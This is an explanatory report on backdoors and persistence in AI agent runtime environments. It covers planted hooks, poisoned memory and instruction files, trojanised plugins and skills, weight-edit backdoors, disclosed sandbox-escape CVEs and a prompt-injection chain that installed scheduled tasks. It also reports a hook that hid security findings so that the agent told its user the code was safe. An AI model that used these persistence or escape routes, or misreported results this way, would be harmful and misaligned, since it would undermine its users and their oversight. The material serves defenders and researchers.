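# Backdoors in AI Agent Runtime Environments and Why Security Teams Rarely Detect Them

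## Agent runtimes, backdoors and how security teams watch computers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a file system, a terminal or a web service. The model on its own only produces text. A program called the harness assembles the model's input, runs the tools and stores state between sessions. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw are harnesses. The agent's runtime environment is the harness plus the machine, files, credentials and services it works with. A runtime backdoor is a hidden change to that environment that gives an attacker lasting influence over the agent or its machine.

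The change can be as small as one entry in a settings file or one sentence in a saved note. The harness rereads these files each time it starts, so the change takes effect each time, even if the attacker's original way in has been closed. Many of the files are plain text that developers and the agents themselves edit during normal work.

### One session from start to finish

The first time a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, it displays a dialog where they can choose whether to trust the folder. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, Claude Code does not apply some of the project's configuration until the developer accepts. It then saves the answer for that folder, although later updates may change the folder's contents.

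Claude Code also reads settings in layers, from highest priority to lowest: the organisation's managed policy, options typed at the command line, the developer's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's general preferences. If two layers give different values for the same option, Claude Code uses the value from the higher layer, but it merges lists and lifecycle hooks. A hook is a setting that makes the harness run a command when some event occurs, such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool runs. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, user, project and private settings each add their own hooks. A hook in a shared project file therefore runs alongside the developer's own hooks.

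Then the harness gathers text for the model. It looks in the current folder and every folder above it for instruction files, which hold standing guidance such as build commands and coding conventions. As Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains, the harness joins all the instruction files it finds, and these can import other files up to four levels deep. It loads instruction files in subfolders only when the model reads something there. It also loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file for agent memory, the notes the model has written for itself from earlier corrections and discoveries.

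Extensions also load at this point. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for some kind of work. The model gets only the skill's description at first, and the full text when it uses the skill. An MCP server is a program that provides tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The harness starts a local MCP server as a process on the developer's machine. A plugin can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers into one installable unit.

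The model then starts on the failing test. It proposes an action, such as running the test suite, and the harness checks permission rules to decide whether to deny the action, ask the developer or allow it. In manual mode, the harness asks before file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in current versions, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. If the command is allowed, the harness runs it and returns the output, which the model reads before proposing the next step. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal.

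During a session, the harness writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text transcript on the developer's disk, and the model may add notes to its memory. A new session starts without the old conversation, but it loads the instruction files and the memory from disk. When the conversation in a long session outgrows the available space, the harness condenses it into a summary and reloads the project's main instruction file and the memory from disk. Closing a session, or letting it run until the early messages drop out, clears the conversation but doesn't change the files.

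Anthropic also provides a bare start mode that skips hooks, plugins, MCP servers, memory and instruction files, and nearly all skills. It recommends this mode for automated jobs that need the same result on every machine. This implies that in an ordinary session, the same model given the same request may behave differently on two machines because of what is stored on each.

### Backdoors and persistence in ordinary computing

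A backdoor, in the older sense, is a covert way around a system's normal login or encryption. An attacker has persistence when their access survives restarts, new sessions and partial clean-up. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. A stolen password that nobody changes gives persistence without a backdoor, while a backdoor that exists only in a running program disappears when the machine restarts. On ordinary computers, attackers usually get persistence from legitimate features such as the list of programs that start at login, the task scheduler and the file of keys accepted for remote login.

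The best-known recent case of a trusted component turned into a backdoor is XZ Utils, a compression package present in most Linux distributions. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning maintainer rights on the project. In February 2024, they added hidden code that let the holder of a private key run commands on affected machines through OpenSSH, the standard remote-login software. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found it the next month while investigating why logins were using so much processor time.

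Runtime backdoors work in the same basic way. The user runs the altered part because it came from a source they already trusted, and everything else keeps working. The attacker's work is different, because Jia Tan had to hide compiled code inside a build process, whereas an agent's settings and notes are readable text. This should make them easier to review, but it helps only if someone checks them.

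### A command the harness runs, or text the model reads

An attacker who alters the runtime environment can gain influence in two different ways, and much of the evidence about prevention and detection applies to only one.

On the first route, the harness runs a command without asking the model. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this route across seven harnesses and distinguished what produces an event from what handles it. The model can influence whether an event happens. For example, a hook tied to file edits never fires if the model never edits a file. Once the event has happened, the harness looks up the hook and starts the command through its own control path, with the privileges that the hook's process has on the host machine. The model need not see the command, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not block this route. Permission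 rules do not obviously help either, because they govern the tools that the model calls, and a command hook is not one of those calls.

On the second route, the model reads text and may or may not follow it. Anthropic describes instruction files and memory as context, in contrast to settings, which the program enforces whatever the model does. It adds that models follow specific, concise instructions more consistently than vague ones. It recommends writing a hook to block an action regardless of what the model does. This is sound advice for defenders, and it also shows why an attacker who could use either route might prefer the first. A planted command runs whenever its event occurs, without depending on the model to follow an instruction each time.

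The second route does not require an attacker to be able to install anything, only to get text into a file that the model will read again. Prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as though it were an instruction, normally lasts only as long as the text stays in the conversation. But if the agent saves the text to memory, it comes back in later sessions as one of the agent's own notes, which may not show that the text came from a stranger's web page.

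Several parts of a harness can carry both kinds of change.

| Part | Can it make the harness run a command? | Can it put text before the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle hook | Yes, whenever its event occurs | Yes, if the hook returns text for the conversation |
| Local MCP server | Yes, the harness starts the server as a process | Yes, through tool names, descriptions and results |
| Instruction file | No | Yes, at the start of a session or on entering a subfolder |
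| Agent memory | No | Yes, at the start of a session |
| Skill | Not merely by loading its instructions | Yes, a description first and the full text on use |
| Plugin | Yes, through the hooks and servers it contains | Yes, through the skills and servers it contains |

The two routes overlap slightly more than the table suggests. Some hooks send a question to a model or start a second agent, so the result can still depend on a model's judgement. And a planted sentence that the model follows usually leads it to run a command, since that is how the agent does its work. The routes still leave different evidence for an investigator. A hook leaves a process that the harness started without the model proposing it, while a planted sentence leaves only agent actions, each of which may look like part of the job.

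### How the attacker gets in first

Nearly all work on runtime backdoors assumes that the attacker already has some access to the environment, though how much access varies a good deal.

One common starting point is a stolen developer token, a string that a program uses instead of a password to log in to a code host or package registry. Anyone holding a token with sufficient rights can change a shared repository, including the settings and instruction files that colleagues' harnesses will load. Attackers can also use a malicious package, a software library that runs code on the developer's machine, often during installation, and can write to any file the developer can.

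A trojanised plugin requires less of the attacker. In the threat model of Li and colleagues, the attacker publishes a harmless plugin in a public marketplace, waits for people to install it, and later releases an update under the same name that adds a hook. The attacker has no access to the victim's machine or repositories, cannot force anyone to install the plugin, and cannot trigger the event that runs the hook. In their demonstration on Claude Code, an update to a plugin the user already trusted added three new hooks, and the harness loaded them without prompting the user to approve any of them individually.

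An attacker needs the least access when the agent itself saves the attacker's text. The attacker puts the text where an agent is likely to read it, such as a web page or a bug report, and the agent copies part of it into memory or an instruction file. The attacker doesn't have to steal a credential or run a foreign program.

How much an attacker gains from a backdoor in the agent depends on the access they already have. Someone who can already run code as the developer can steal files, install ordinary malware and do most other things without one. For an attacker who got in through a stolen token or a malicious package, the backdoor mostly adds time, because it could remain after defenders revoke the token or delete the package. A plugin publisher or the writer of a web page gains much more, because they had no access to the developer's machine before the agent's runtime environment provided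 it.

### Backdoors in the model's weights

An attacker can also alter the model instead of the harness. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this at Microsoft by editing fewer than ten neurons, small computing units controlled by the model's weights (its stored numbers). They chose last-layer neurons that barely affect normal predictions and edited them to force the model to output a short command only when a chosen string appears in the agent's context. This took roughly one neuron for each word fragment of the command. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a small model for terminal work, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons was enough. The edited model predicted the whole command in at least 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. This attacker controls the weights but not the harness, so reinstalling the harness would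 not remove the backdoor. A runtime backdoor is in the harness and would remain after a switch to a clean model. The neuron edits do leave traces. Given one saved copy of a model at a time and no clean original for comparison, GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of 114 edited copies and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56%. However, Astra gave no verdict on 99% of the clean copies, and Opus judged 41% of the edited ones clean. A purpose-built detector that AI agents helped to design caught 91% of the edited copies in its test set and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones, though all the edited copies came from the same attack method. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, and its researchers hold that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

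That last condition is harder to meet for an agent's runtime environment. A released model or program has an original version, but a memory file that the agent rewrites as it works does not. Instruction files have a history if the team keeps them under version control, but a reviewer still has to judge whether a colleague intended each change.

### What security teams see and do

Many organisations monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that runs on each laptop and server. It records file changes, network connections and the processes that start, typically with the program's name, its full command line, the user account and the parent process (the program that started it). The software sends these records, called telemetry, to a central service, which compares them with rules and statistical models of attacks. A match raises an alert, and the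 software can also stop the process or cut the machine off from the network.

Older antivirus software mainly compares files with a catalogue of known malicious ones. EDR relies more on behaviour, and the parent process is one of its best clues. A word processor that starts a command shell is a classic warning sign, because documents rarely need one. A harness routinely starts shells, so the parent process is a much weaker clue there.

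EDR covers what happens on the computer itself. Login services, cloud platforms, code hosts and network equipment keep separate logs, and larger organisations copy these into a central store, usually a security information and event management (SIEM) system. An analyst can then connect records that mean little separately, such as a token used from an unfamiliar address and a change to a shared settings file four minutes later. The session transcript that a harness writes could be a valuable addition, since it records what the agent read as well as what it ran. Claude Code keeps this transcript on the developer's disk by default, so a central team can use it only if somebody has arranged to collect it.

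A security operations team works through alerts. An analyst decides whether each alert has a harmless explanation and, if not, works out what ran, under whose account and what else it touched. The team then isolates the machine, removes the malicious software, revokes the credentials and looks for other ways back in that the attacker might have left. A runtime backdoor can survive an otherwise competent response if this last search misses it. A team that knows to check the task scheduler and the login keys, but has never looked at how a harness starts, may delete the package, replace the token and close the case with the hook still in place.

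An attack can go unnoticed because the sensor never records the relevant event, because no rule treats the recorded event as suspicious, or because a tired analyst dismisses the alert. A file scanner test covers only a small part of this process, so a good score does not mean that a working security team would have caught the attack.

Tests of detectors often report recall, the share of malicious cases that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real depends on both rates and on how common attacks are. As a hypothetical example, a company might use the purpose-built detector for edited models to scan 1,000 models, ten of which carry a backdoor. At the rates that Zeng and colleagues measured, the detector would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 96 of the 990 clean models. Fewer than one in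 ten flagged models would have a backdoor, and someone would have to examine all 105 to find them.

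## Where a planted change survives, according to threat analyses and disclosed flaws

To close every way back into an agent's runtime environment, a responder has to know where a planted change can survive. Three threat analyses from 2026 identify those places. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines a scenario, named Order 66 after the command in *Star Wars*, in which many trusted agents carry a dormant harmful rule until a later message activates it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows a skill from its author to the user's machine and lists the attacks possible at each stage. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied lifecycle hooks.) *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on 12 open-source agents that carry out penetration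 tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system.

### Three ways to sort the same files

Matsuoka calls a planted change latent if it alters what the system will do later but stays inactive in ordinary use, and durable if clearing the current conversation does not remove it. In this analysis, the reset required depends on where the change was planted. A responder has to rebuild a memory store from records of known origin, and restore startup prompts and identity files from a signed copy that the agent cannot alter. For a skill, plugin or hook, the responder has to uninstall it, rebuild the runtime and replace every credential it could reach.

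Pasquini and colleagues focus more on how reliably a change takes effect. They call it hard persistence when the attacker modifies the application's code or configuration, or plants code on the machine that runs the harness. In soft persistence, the attacker alters stored information that the agent will read again, such as its memory or skills, so the effect depends on how the model responds. These categories closely match the previous section's two routes, a command that the harness runs and text that the model reads.

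Pasquini and colleagues assumed that after every job, operators rebuild the container where the agent runs its commands, so they did not count control of that container alone as persistence. They still achieved hard persistence on 10 of the 12 agents and soft persistence on one more. These penetration-testing agents have unusually broad permissions because network scanning tools need them. The proportion is therefore a poor guide to ordinary coding agents, though the definitions of hard and soft persistence carry over better.

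*Towards Secure Agent Skills* lists persistence as one of seven threat categories and describes two threats within it. In the first, a skill writes harmful text into the instruction files that the agent reads at startup. In the second, a skill changes configuration files to create a backdoor or approve dangerous operations in advance. Both edits remain after the user deletes the skill, and Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that deletion is not enough to repair the damage.

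The three analyses agree about configuration but classify text differently. Li, Wu and colleagues file instruction files under memory, while Matsuoka groups them with harness policy and treats memory separately. Pasquini and colleagues class skills as soft persistence, whereas Matsuoka groups them with plugins and hooks because all three need the same reset. A responder probably needs to know both how a change takes effect, to decide what traces to look for, and where it is stored, to decide what to restore.

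ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies planted changes differently. Its configuration technique covers changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources, the settings of connected tools and the controls that require human approval, according to MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*. Such a change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. Memory falls under MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, and altered tools fall under MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*. A team that builds its checklist from the configuration entry alone would miss poisoned memory and altered tools.

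The table combines these analyses with the loading rules from the previous section.

| Place | Who can change it | When it loads | Must the model cooperate? | What removes the change | How it can spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness settings, including hooks | The developer, any program running as the developer, anyone who can edit a shared project | At startup; a hook runs when its event occurs | No | Restoring a known-good copy of every settings layer | Shared repositories; malware that copies the entry into other projects |
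| Instruction and identity files | The same people and programs, plus the agent if it may edit them | At the start of a session; in OpenClaw, the identity file enters every interaction | Yes | Restoring an approved version and stopping anything that rewrites it | Shared repositories, templates, messages between agents |
| Agent memory | The agent, which may copy outside text; any program that can write to the store | At the start of a session, or when the agent retrieves a related note | Yes | Rebuilding the store from entries of known origin | Shared or synchronised memory |
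| Skills and plugins | The publisher, anyone who takes over the publisher's account, programs running as the developer | Descriptions at startup, full text on use, plugin hooks at their events | For text, yes; for a plugin's hooks and servers, no | Uninstalling, checking what the package wrote elsewhere, replacing credentials | Marketplace updates and copies on other sites |
| MCP servers and service connections | The developer, shared project settings, the server's operator, sometimes the agent | When the harness starts or connects | For the server's own code, no; for its descriptions and for requests sent to the agent, yes | Removing the connection and revoking its tokens | One server or account that serves many agents |

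### Flaws in how Claude Code loads its settings

Three disclosed flaws in Claude Code concern the first row. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw, and Anthropic has fixed all three.

Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted the startup trust dialog, according to *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. An attacker only needed the user to start Claude Code in a folder whose contents the attacker controlled. Li, Wu and colleagues report that the security company Check Point traced the problem to two paths. Hooks in the project's settings could run as Claude Code started, and a project file could approve MCP servers without asking the user.

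The second flaw involved a project setting that could redirect Claude Code's model requests to an attacker's address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, versions before 2.0.65 read this setting and sent requests as soon as someone opened the repository, before the trust prompt appeared, which could leak the user's API key. More than the key is at risk while such a setting stays in force. Writing for Google in *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) point out that the outside server could receive prompts and source code while the agent appears to work normally. They add that it might also return harmful instructions or insert weaknesses into the developer's code.

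In both cases, the fix delayed the dangerous step until after the user consents. Project settings can still define hooks and redirect traffic, because developers use these features, so a planted change could survive there. A user who trusts a folder today and downloads a colleague's altered settings next month may therefore run a new hook even if the harness has no flaw.

The third flaw is closer to a full runtime backdoor. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach on the machine. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-25725, reports that before version 2.1.2 the sandbox did not protect the project's shared settings file if that file did not exist when the session began. Malicious code already running in the sandbox could create the file and put a hook in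 it. When the user next restarted Claude Code, the hook would run outside the sandbox with the host machine's privileges.

Here the attacker already had to be running code in the sandbox, and the planted setting turned that limited, temporary access into lasting and much wider access. Version 2.1.2 prevents the write, but a hook planted before the update would presumably stay in the settings file until somebody found it. Anyone who ran untrusted code under an older version therefore has a reason to check that file as well as the version number.

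PentestGPT, one of the 12 agents that Pasquini and colleagues attacked, had the same weakness. Code that was supposed to be confined could edit a file that the harness trusted at the next start. PentestGPT is built on Claude Code, and in its default setup the account that ran the agent's commands could also write to the harness's settings. A hook planted there would run again in every later session.

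These records show that a route existed in particular versions, but they are a weak guide to whether anyone used it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a judgement on exploitation to many CVE records. It entered "none" for MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* and *CVE-2026-21852* on the day the National Vulnerability Database published each flaw, and for the sandbox flaw about 70 minutes after publication. Judgements made that early cannot cover later attacks, and a judgement made at any date would miss attacks that nobody noticed. GitHub scored the severity of the three flaws at 8.7, 5.3 and 7.7 out of 10, but the base score rates how easy an attack is and how much harm it does, not whether anyone has carried it out or how long access lasts.

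### Instruction files and the question of who is responsible

In March 2025, researchers at the AI security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack that changes only rules files, which hold instructions for the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The researchers hid instructions in a rules file so that a person viewing it would not see them. The assistant read them and inserted weaknesses or malicious scripts into the code it wrote. PromptRiskDB's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a copy of the ATLAS entry with its case studies, summarises the demonstration.

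The attacker needs no access to the victim's machine, because developers copy rules files from open-source projects and community collections. Deleting the rules file does not remove the code that the assistant wrote under its influence, which the developer may already have shipped to customers.

Cursor judged the risk to be the user's responsibility, while GitHub added a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. A harmful instruction in plain view would not trigger that warning. Cursor's position is not unreasonable, since a program cannot easily determine which instructions its user wants, but it leaves the review to people who may have copied the file to save time.

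PromptRiskDB lists three case studies under this technique, all of them exercises by researchers, and links no defence to it. Two of them involve OpenClaw. In one, from February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer began with a web page whose text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model. The model then ran a script without asking the user. The script planted instructions that entered the system prompt of future sessions, and through them the attacker could issue new commands. *Exploring the security risks of AI assistants like OpenClaw* is HiddenLayer's own account of the attack, which MITRE (2026) also describes in its investigation of OpenClaw.

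### Memory, where the source of an entry is easily lost

Matsuoka cites research that identifies four channels through which text enters an agent's memory. The agent may save something because a user asks it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep notes. The harness may condense a long conversation and carry outside text into the summary. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure for future use, which preserves any poisoned content from the task.

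In Matsuoka's two-stage construction, one document leads the agent to save a conditional rule and do nothing else, so the first stage causes no visible harm. Weeks later, a message leads the agent to retrieve the rule and act on it. The document and the message may come from different people, and each may look harmless on its own. If a team investigates the final action and deletes only the message, the saved rule remains.

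Memory is easier to clean than code in one respect, because erasing the whole store removes everything in it. But the agent also loses its useful notes, so a team will usually want to delete selectively. That requires a record of where each entry came from, since without one the responder can only judge entries by their wording.

### Skills and plugins that stay approved after they change

Li, Wu and colleagues object that when a user installs a skill, their approval attaches to the skill's identity rather than to the version they saw, so it also covers later changes, as in the plugin update described earlier. The approval is also broader than the user is likely to think. A skill can list the tools it needs, but the standard does not require harnesses to enforce that list. Claude Code applies it, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it, so the same skill can have different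 powers in different harnesses.

A skill is harder to remove than a conventional online service. It is a folder of ordinary files that the user copies, so when a marketplace deletes a listing, the copies on users' machines and on other sites remain, and the standard has no way to recall them. Li, Wu and colleagues also cite a scan of 142,836 published skills that found 17,822, about one in eight, referred to outside sources of instructions that users had no good reason to trust. Responders therefore have to check what a skill fetches as well as what it contains.

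Pasquini and colleagues describe a case in which the lasting change was itself a skill. RedAmon, another of their penetration-testing agents, let the container that ran its commands register new skills in a central database without checking who owned them. The harness enabled each new skill by default and included its description in every request to the model. Because the skill was stored in the database, it survived restarts and a full rebuild of the containers. The researchers still class this as soft persistence because the attack depended on the model acting on the text, even though the storage was as durable as any configuration file.

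### Connections to other services

An attacker can exploit an agent's connections by changing the list of services the agent trusts or the behaviour of a service already on it. With MCP, a project's settings can add a server, and a server's operator can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. Matsuoka notes that a malicious server needs no file or email access of its own if its descriptions can get the model to use another server that has that access. A responder may then see a trusted email tool misbehave and have no immediate reason to suspect the malicious server.

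The best-documented flaw of this kind involves OpenClaw's control page. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), versions before 2026.1.29 accepted a server address from a web link, connected to it without asking and sent a login token. One click on a malicious link could therefore give an attacker the token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that the attacker could then use it to connect to the victim's gateway, the part of OpenClaw that handles requests, change the sandbox and tool settings, and run privileged actions. Making the gateway reachable only from the victim's own computer did not prevent this, because the victim's browser opened the connection from that computer.

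As MITRE describes the full chain, the attacker turned off the requirement for user confirmation, broke out of the container and ran commands on the host. The changed settings helped the attacker gain more access and could also have preserved that access afterwards. OpenClaw's maintainer released the fix on 30 January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). Updating stops the leak, but a victim would still need to replace the stolen token and restore any settings the attacker had weakened.

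GCVE's *CVE-2026-25253* records that a proof of concept was public by 3 February. This is more than CISA recorded for the Claude Code flaws, but a proof of concept is not evidence that anyone was compromised.

### An attack that used several places at once

The fullest demonstration of persistence, in *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* from the security company Zenity, exploited no software flaw. In its hypothetical scenario, an employee runs OpenClaw on a workstation and connects it to the company's Slack and Google accounts. The attacker can only get a document to the agent, one that begins with ordinary business text and contains an injected instruction further down.

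While handling the document, the agent added a chat connection that the attacker controlled. The attacker could then send the agent requests through that connection and use any permissions the employee had granted. The researchers used it to find files, copy them out and delete the originals. They then altered OpenClaw's identity file, which the harness includes in every interaction, to make the agent fetch further instructions from an outside address. They also had the agent create a scheduled Windows task that rewrote the file at regular intervals. Finally, they had the agent install conventional remote-control malware.

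After the scheduled task was in place, removing the chat connection no longer ended the attacker's influence. Restoring the identity file would not have been enough either, because the task would alter it again. The attack combined what Pasquini and colleagues call hard and soft persistence: the task ran regardless of the model's behavior, while the identity file worked only if the model followed it. A responder who treated the attack only as prompt injection or only as malware would probably have missed either the task or the altered file.

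Every step used an intended feature, so there was no patch to wait for. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, recommended that users require approval for new connections and lasting changes, and protect the agent's core files from modification while it runs. Underhill also reported no indication that attackers were using the method as of 4 February 2026. Because a feature that works as designed gets no CVE number, a vulnerability database can list only some of the places where a change survives.

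Zenity Labs also reports that the new chat connection triggered no alerts. This is weak evidence about detection, because the account doesn't describe any security software on the test machine. The later steps might well have been more visible, because EDR products commonly record new scheduled tasks and newly downloaded programs.

### From one machine to many

Most places in the table can carry a change to other machines without agents contacting each other. A shared repository delivers the same settings to every colleague, and a marketplace delivers the same plugin update to every user. Matsuoka treats spread from agent to agent as a separate mechanism and uses a small calculation to show why it is easy to underestimate.

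The example has two groups, networked agents that write messages and shared files, and more isolated agents that read some of that output. Each compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. Within either group alone the infection would die out, because each case leads to fewer than one new case. But the groups also infect each other, so the infection can still grow. When both within-group figures are below one, it grows if the two cross-group figures multiplied together exceed the result of subtracting each within-group figure from one and multiplying the differences. Here 0.40 × 0.55 is 0.22 and (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) is about 0.14, so the infection grows by a factor of 1.092 per generation.

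Matsuoka then supposes that the organisation isolates messages, quarantines imported files, makes startup files read-only and removes infections faster. Lowering the figures to reflect these measures reduces the factor to 0.381, and the infection dies out. All the numbers are invented for illustration, but the test itself carries over to real systems. A security team that assessed its laptops and build servers separately would fail to apply it.

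Researchers have demonstrated each stage of the Order 66 scenario in some form, with widely varying success rates. Matsuoka found no public case, in evidence up to 5 August 2026, that combined a dormant change, spread between agents and large-scale destruction. The paper also rejects adding up the evidence for separate stages, because proof that every stage is possible does not mean the whole chain has been observed, and the odds measured for one stage may change once it depends on another. The same caution applies to the smaller attacks in this section. CVE-2026-25725 shows that sandboxed code could plant a hook, but no advisory reports how often an attacker gets that far, leaves a hook and goes unnoticed.

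### Why these files attract little review

A planted change can survive partly because developers tend to regard settings files as personal preferences. These files usually hold such things as a preferred model, a list of permitted commands and perhaps a hook that tidies the code after each edit. A colleague who would question a changed line in a payment function may pass over one here. Colleagues never see some of the files, because developers normally keep private project settings out of version control and the agent manages its own memory.

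Even a reader who opens the file may struggle to tell a malicious change from a legitimate one. A malicious hook consists of an event and a command, as a useful one does. A malicious instruction tells the agent to do something, like the other instructions in the file. A redirected model address may also be legitimate, because companies use the same setting to send traffic through their own gateways. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't distinguish a planted instruction in a skill from an intended one without knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and that the skill's short description is too vague to establish this.

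Conventional scanners have a similar problem. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra argue that harmful settings and instruction files often pass because they are valid files with no exploit code. They work with VirusTotal, a Google service that runs a submitted file through many security products. One of their examples, a skill that told an agent to send credentials to an outside server, had gone nearly two months without a detection. Another, an editor task file that fetched and ran outside code, went undetected for several days before an analyst confirmed it was malicious.

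Google's researchers chose these examples to promote a Google product that reads such files with a language model. They do not report how many malicious files the scanners caught, so the examples show that scanners miss some but not how often. The third example also shows how hard it can be to identify a planted change. Two settings files sent Claude Code's traffic to little-known outside services, and the researchers found several warning signs about one of the operators, including no verifiable legal entity and payment only in cryptocurrency. They did not show that anyone had planted the files, and a developer looking for cheaper access to the model might have written the same lines on purpose.

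Finally, the files take effect without anyone opening them. A developer who downloads a suspicious program can reconsider before running it, but these files take effect when the developer starts an agent in the folder, which may happen many times a day. The trust dialog is meant to give the developer a chance to reconsider, but it appears only once per folder, when the developer knows least about the contents and is most eager to start work.

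## Experiments with commands that the harness runs itself

A planted hook helps an attacker only if the harness loads it, the event that triggers it occurs and the command does what the attacker wanted. In September 2026, Li and colleagues measured how often all three happen. Their test framework, HookPry, automates the plugin attack from the first section, in which a user installs a harmless plugin and a later update under the same name adds a lifecycle hook.

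### A thousand runs on seven harnesses

The researchers wrote 40 attack cases with ten different aims, such as collecting credentials, altering source code, giving an attacker remote control and creating further persistence. They ran each case on 25 combinations of harness and backend (the model or model service that the harness calls), for 1,000 runs in total. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenClaw, OpenCode, OpenHarness, Hermes and WorkBuddy. The backends were GitHub Copilot and four models (Kimi-K2.6, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each harness ran with three or four of these five backends.

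Every run took place in a temporary environment with invented files and credentials. The researchers started the harness, let it load the hook and sent a request meant to trigger the event. A separate program then looked for the intended effect from outside the harness. A run succeeded only if it passed every check set in advance, so starting a process that achieved nothing did not count.

Of the 1,000 runs, 770 succeeded, 34 succeeded in part and 196 failed. None received the verdict "blocked", which the researchers reserved for cases where the harness explicitly intercepted the attack. Other protections may still have stopped some attacks, because a network rule or a file permission can make a command fail without any notice from the harness. The lack of "blocked" verdicts suggests that the 230 attacks that did not fully succeed would have given a user little warning. The hook fired in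 about 82% of runs, so most of those 230 attacks ended before the attacker's command began.

The test behind the 77% success rate also favoured the attacker, because Li and colleagues assumed that the user had installed the plugin and received the update. They did not measure how often real users would do either.

| Harness | All attacks that succeeded | Spread between backends (standard deviation, percentage points) | Persistence attacks that started | Persistence attacks that succeeded | Privilege escalation attacks that succeeded |
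|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 2.5 | 62.5% | 6.2% | 87.5% |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 9.6 | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 1.1 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 9.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hermes | 92.5% | 7.1 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 100% |

### How much the model mattered

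On Codex CLI, the success rate was the same with every backend, and on OpenClaw and Claude Code it barely changed. One would expect this if the harness runs the command itself once the event fires, with no new decision from the model.

Li and colleagues attribute the larger spread in success rates on the other four harnesses to hooks that fire only if the model calls the tool they are tied to. On OpenHarness, for example, the rate ranged from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot to 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6.

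To measure how much relying on the model lowers an attack's success rate, the researchers took 50 targets from MCPTox, a collection of malicious tool descriptions, and built two versions of each attack for Claude Code. In the direct version, the hook's command carried out the attack. In the text version, the hook only added text to the conversation, and the model had to call a tool to produce the effect. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the direct version succeeded on 46 targets (92%) and the text version on 28 (56%).

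Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's extra decision, but that probably explains only part of it. In 12 of the 22 text versions that failed, the hook never started, so the model had nothing to accept or refuse. Of the 38 that did start, 28 succeeded, or about 74%. This suggests that needing the model's cooperation lowered the attacker's success rate by roughly 18 percentage points, and that the rest of the gap came from hooks that did not run. The published significance test also treats the 92% as exactly known, but the gap is wide enough that a better test would almost certainly still find a difference.

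Claude Code's 92% in this comparison is far above its 52.5% in the main experiment. The two experiments used different backends, but switching backends had changed Claude Code's results by only a few points. The choice of attacks probably accounts for most of the difference, so none of these percentages is a general success rate for malicious hooks.

A hook can also affect the model's later judgement. In one case study, a code-checking tool found serious flaws, but a hook replaced its result with a clean one before the model read it. The model then told the user that the code was safe. An investigator who read only the conversation would have seen the false result and a reasonable answer to it.

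### Why persistence failed on three harnesses

A plugin's hook survives a restart because the harness reloads it with the plugin. The persistence cases in HookPry tested whether the hook's command could also replicate a change in the harness's configuration. Such a change might remain after the user deleted the plugin.

The average success rate for these cases was 55.3%, but no harness was close to it. Four harnesses had rates between 83.3% and 100%, while Claude Code and OpenClaw each had 6.2% (one run in 16) and Codex CLI had 0%. Each harness had only 12 to 16 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

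Li and colleagues credit isolation and file and network access rules. Isolation can confine a process to temporary storage that disappears after the job, and a file permission can stop it from writing to a location the harness later reads. Either could prevent a lasting change but still allow a quick task such as reading a credential. Remote control attacks show a similar pattern for network access. On Codex CLI, they started in 62.5% of cases but never succeeded, as we would expect if the command ran but could not reach the attacker's server.

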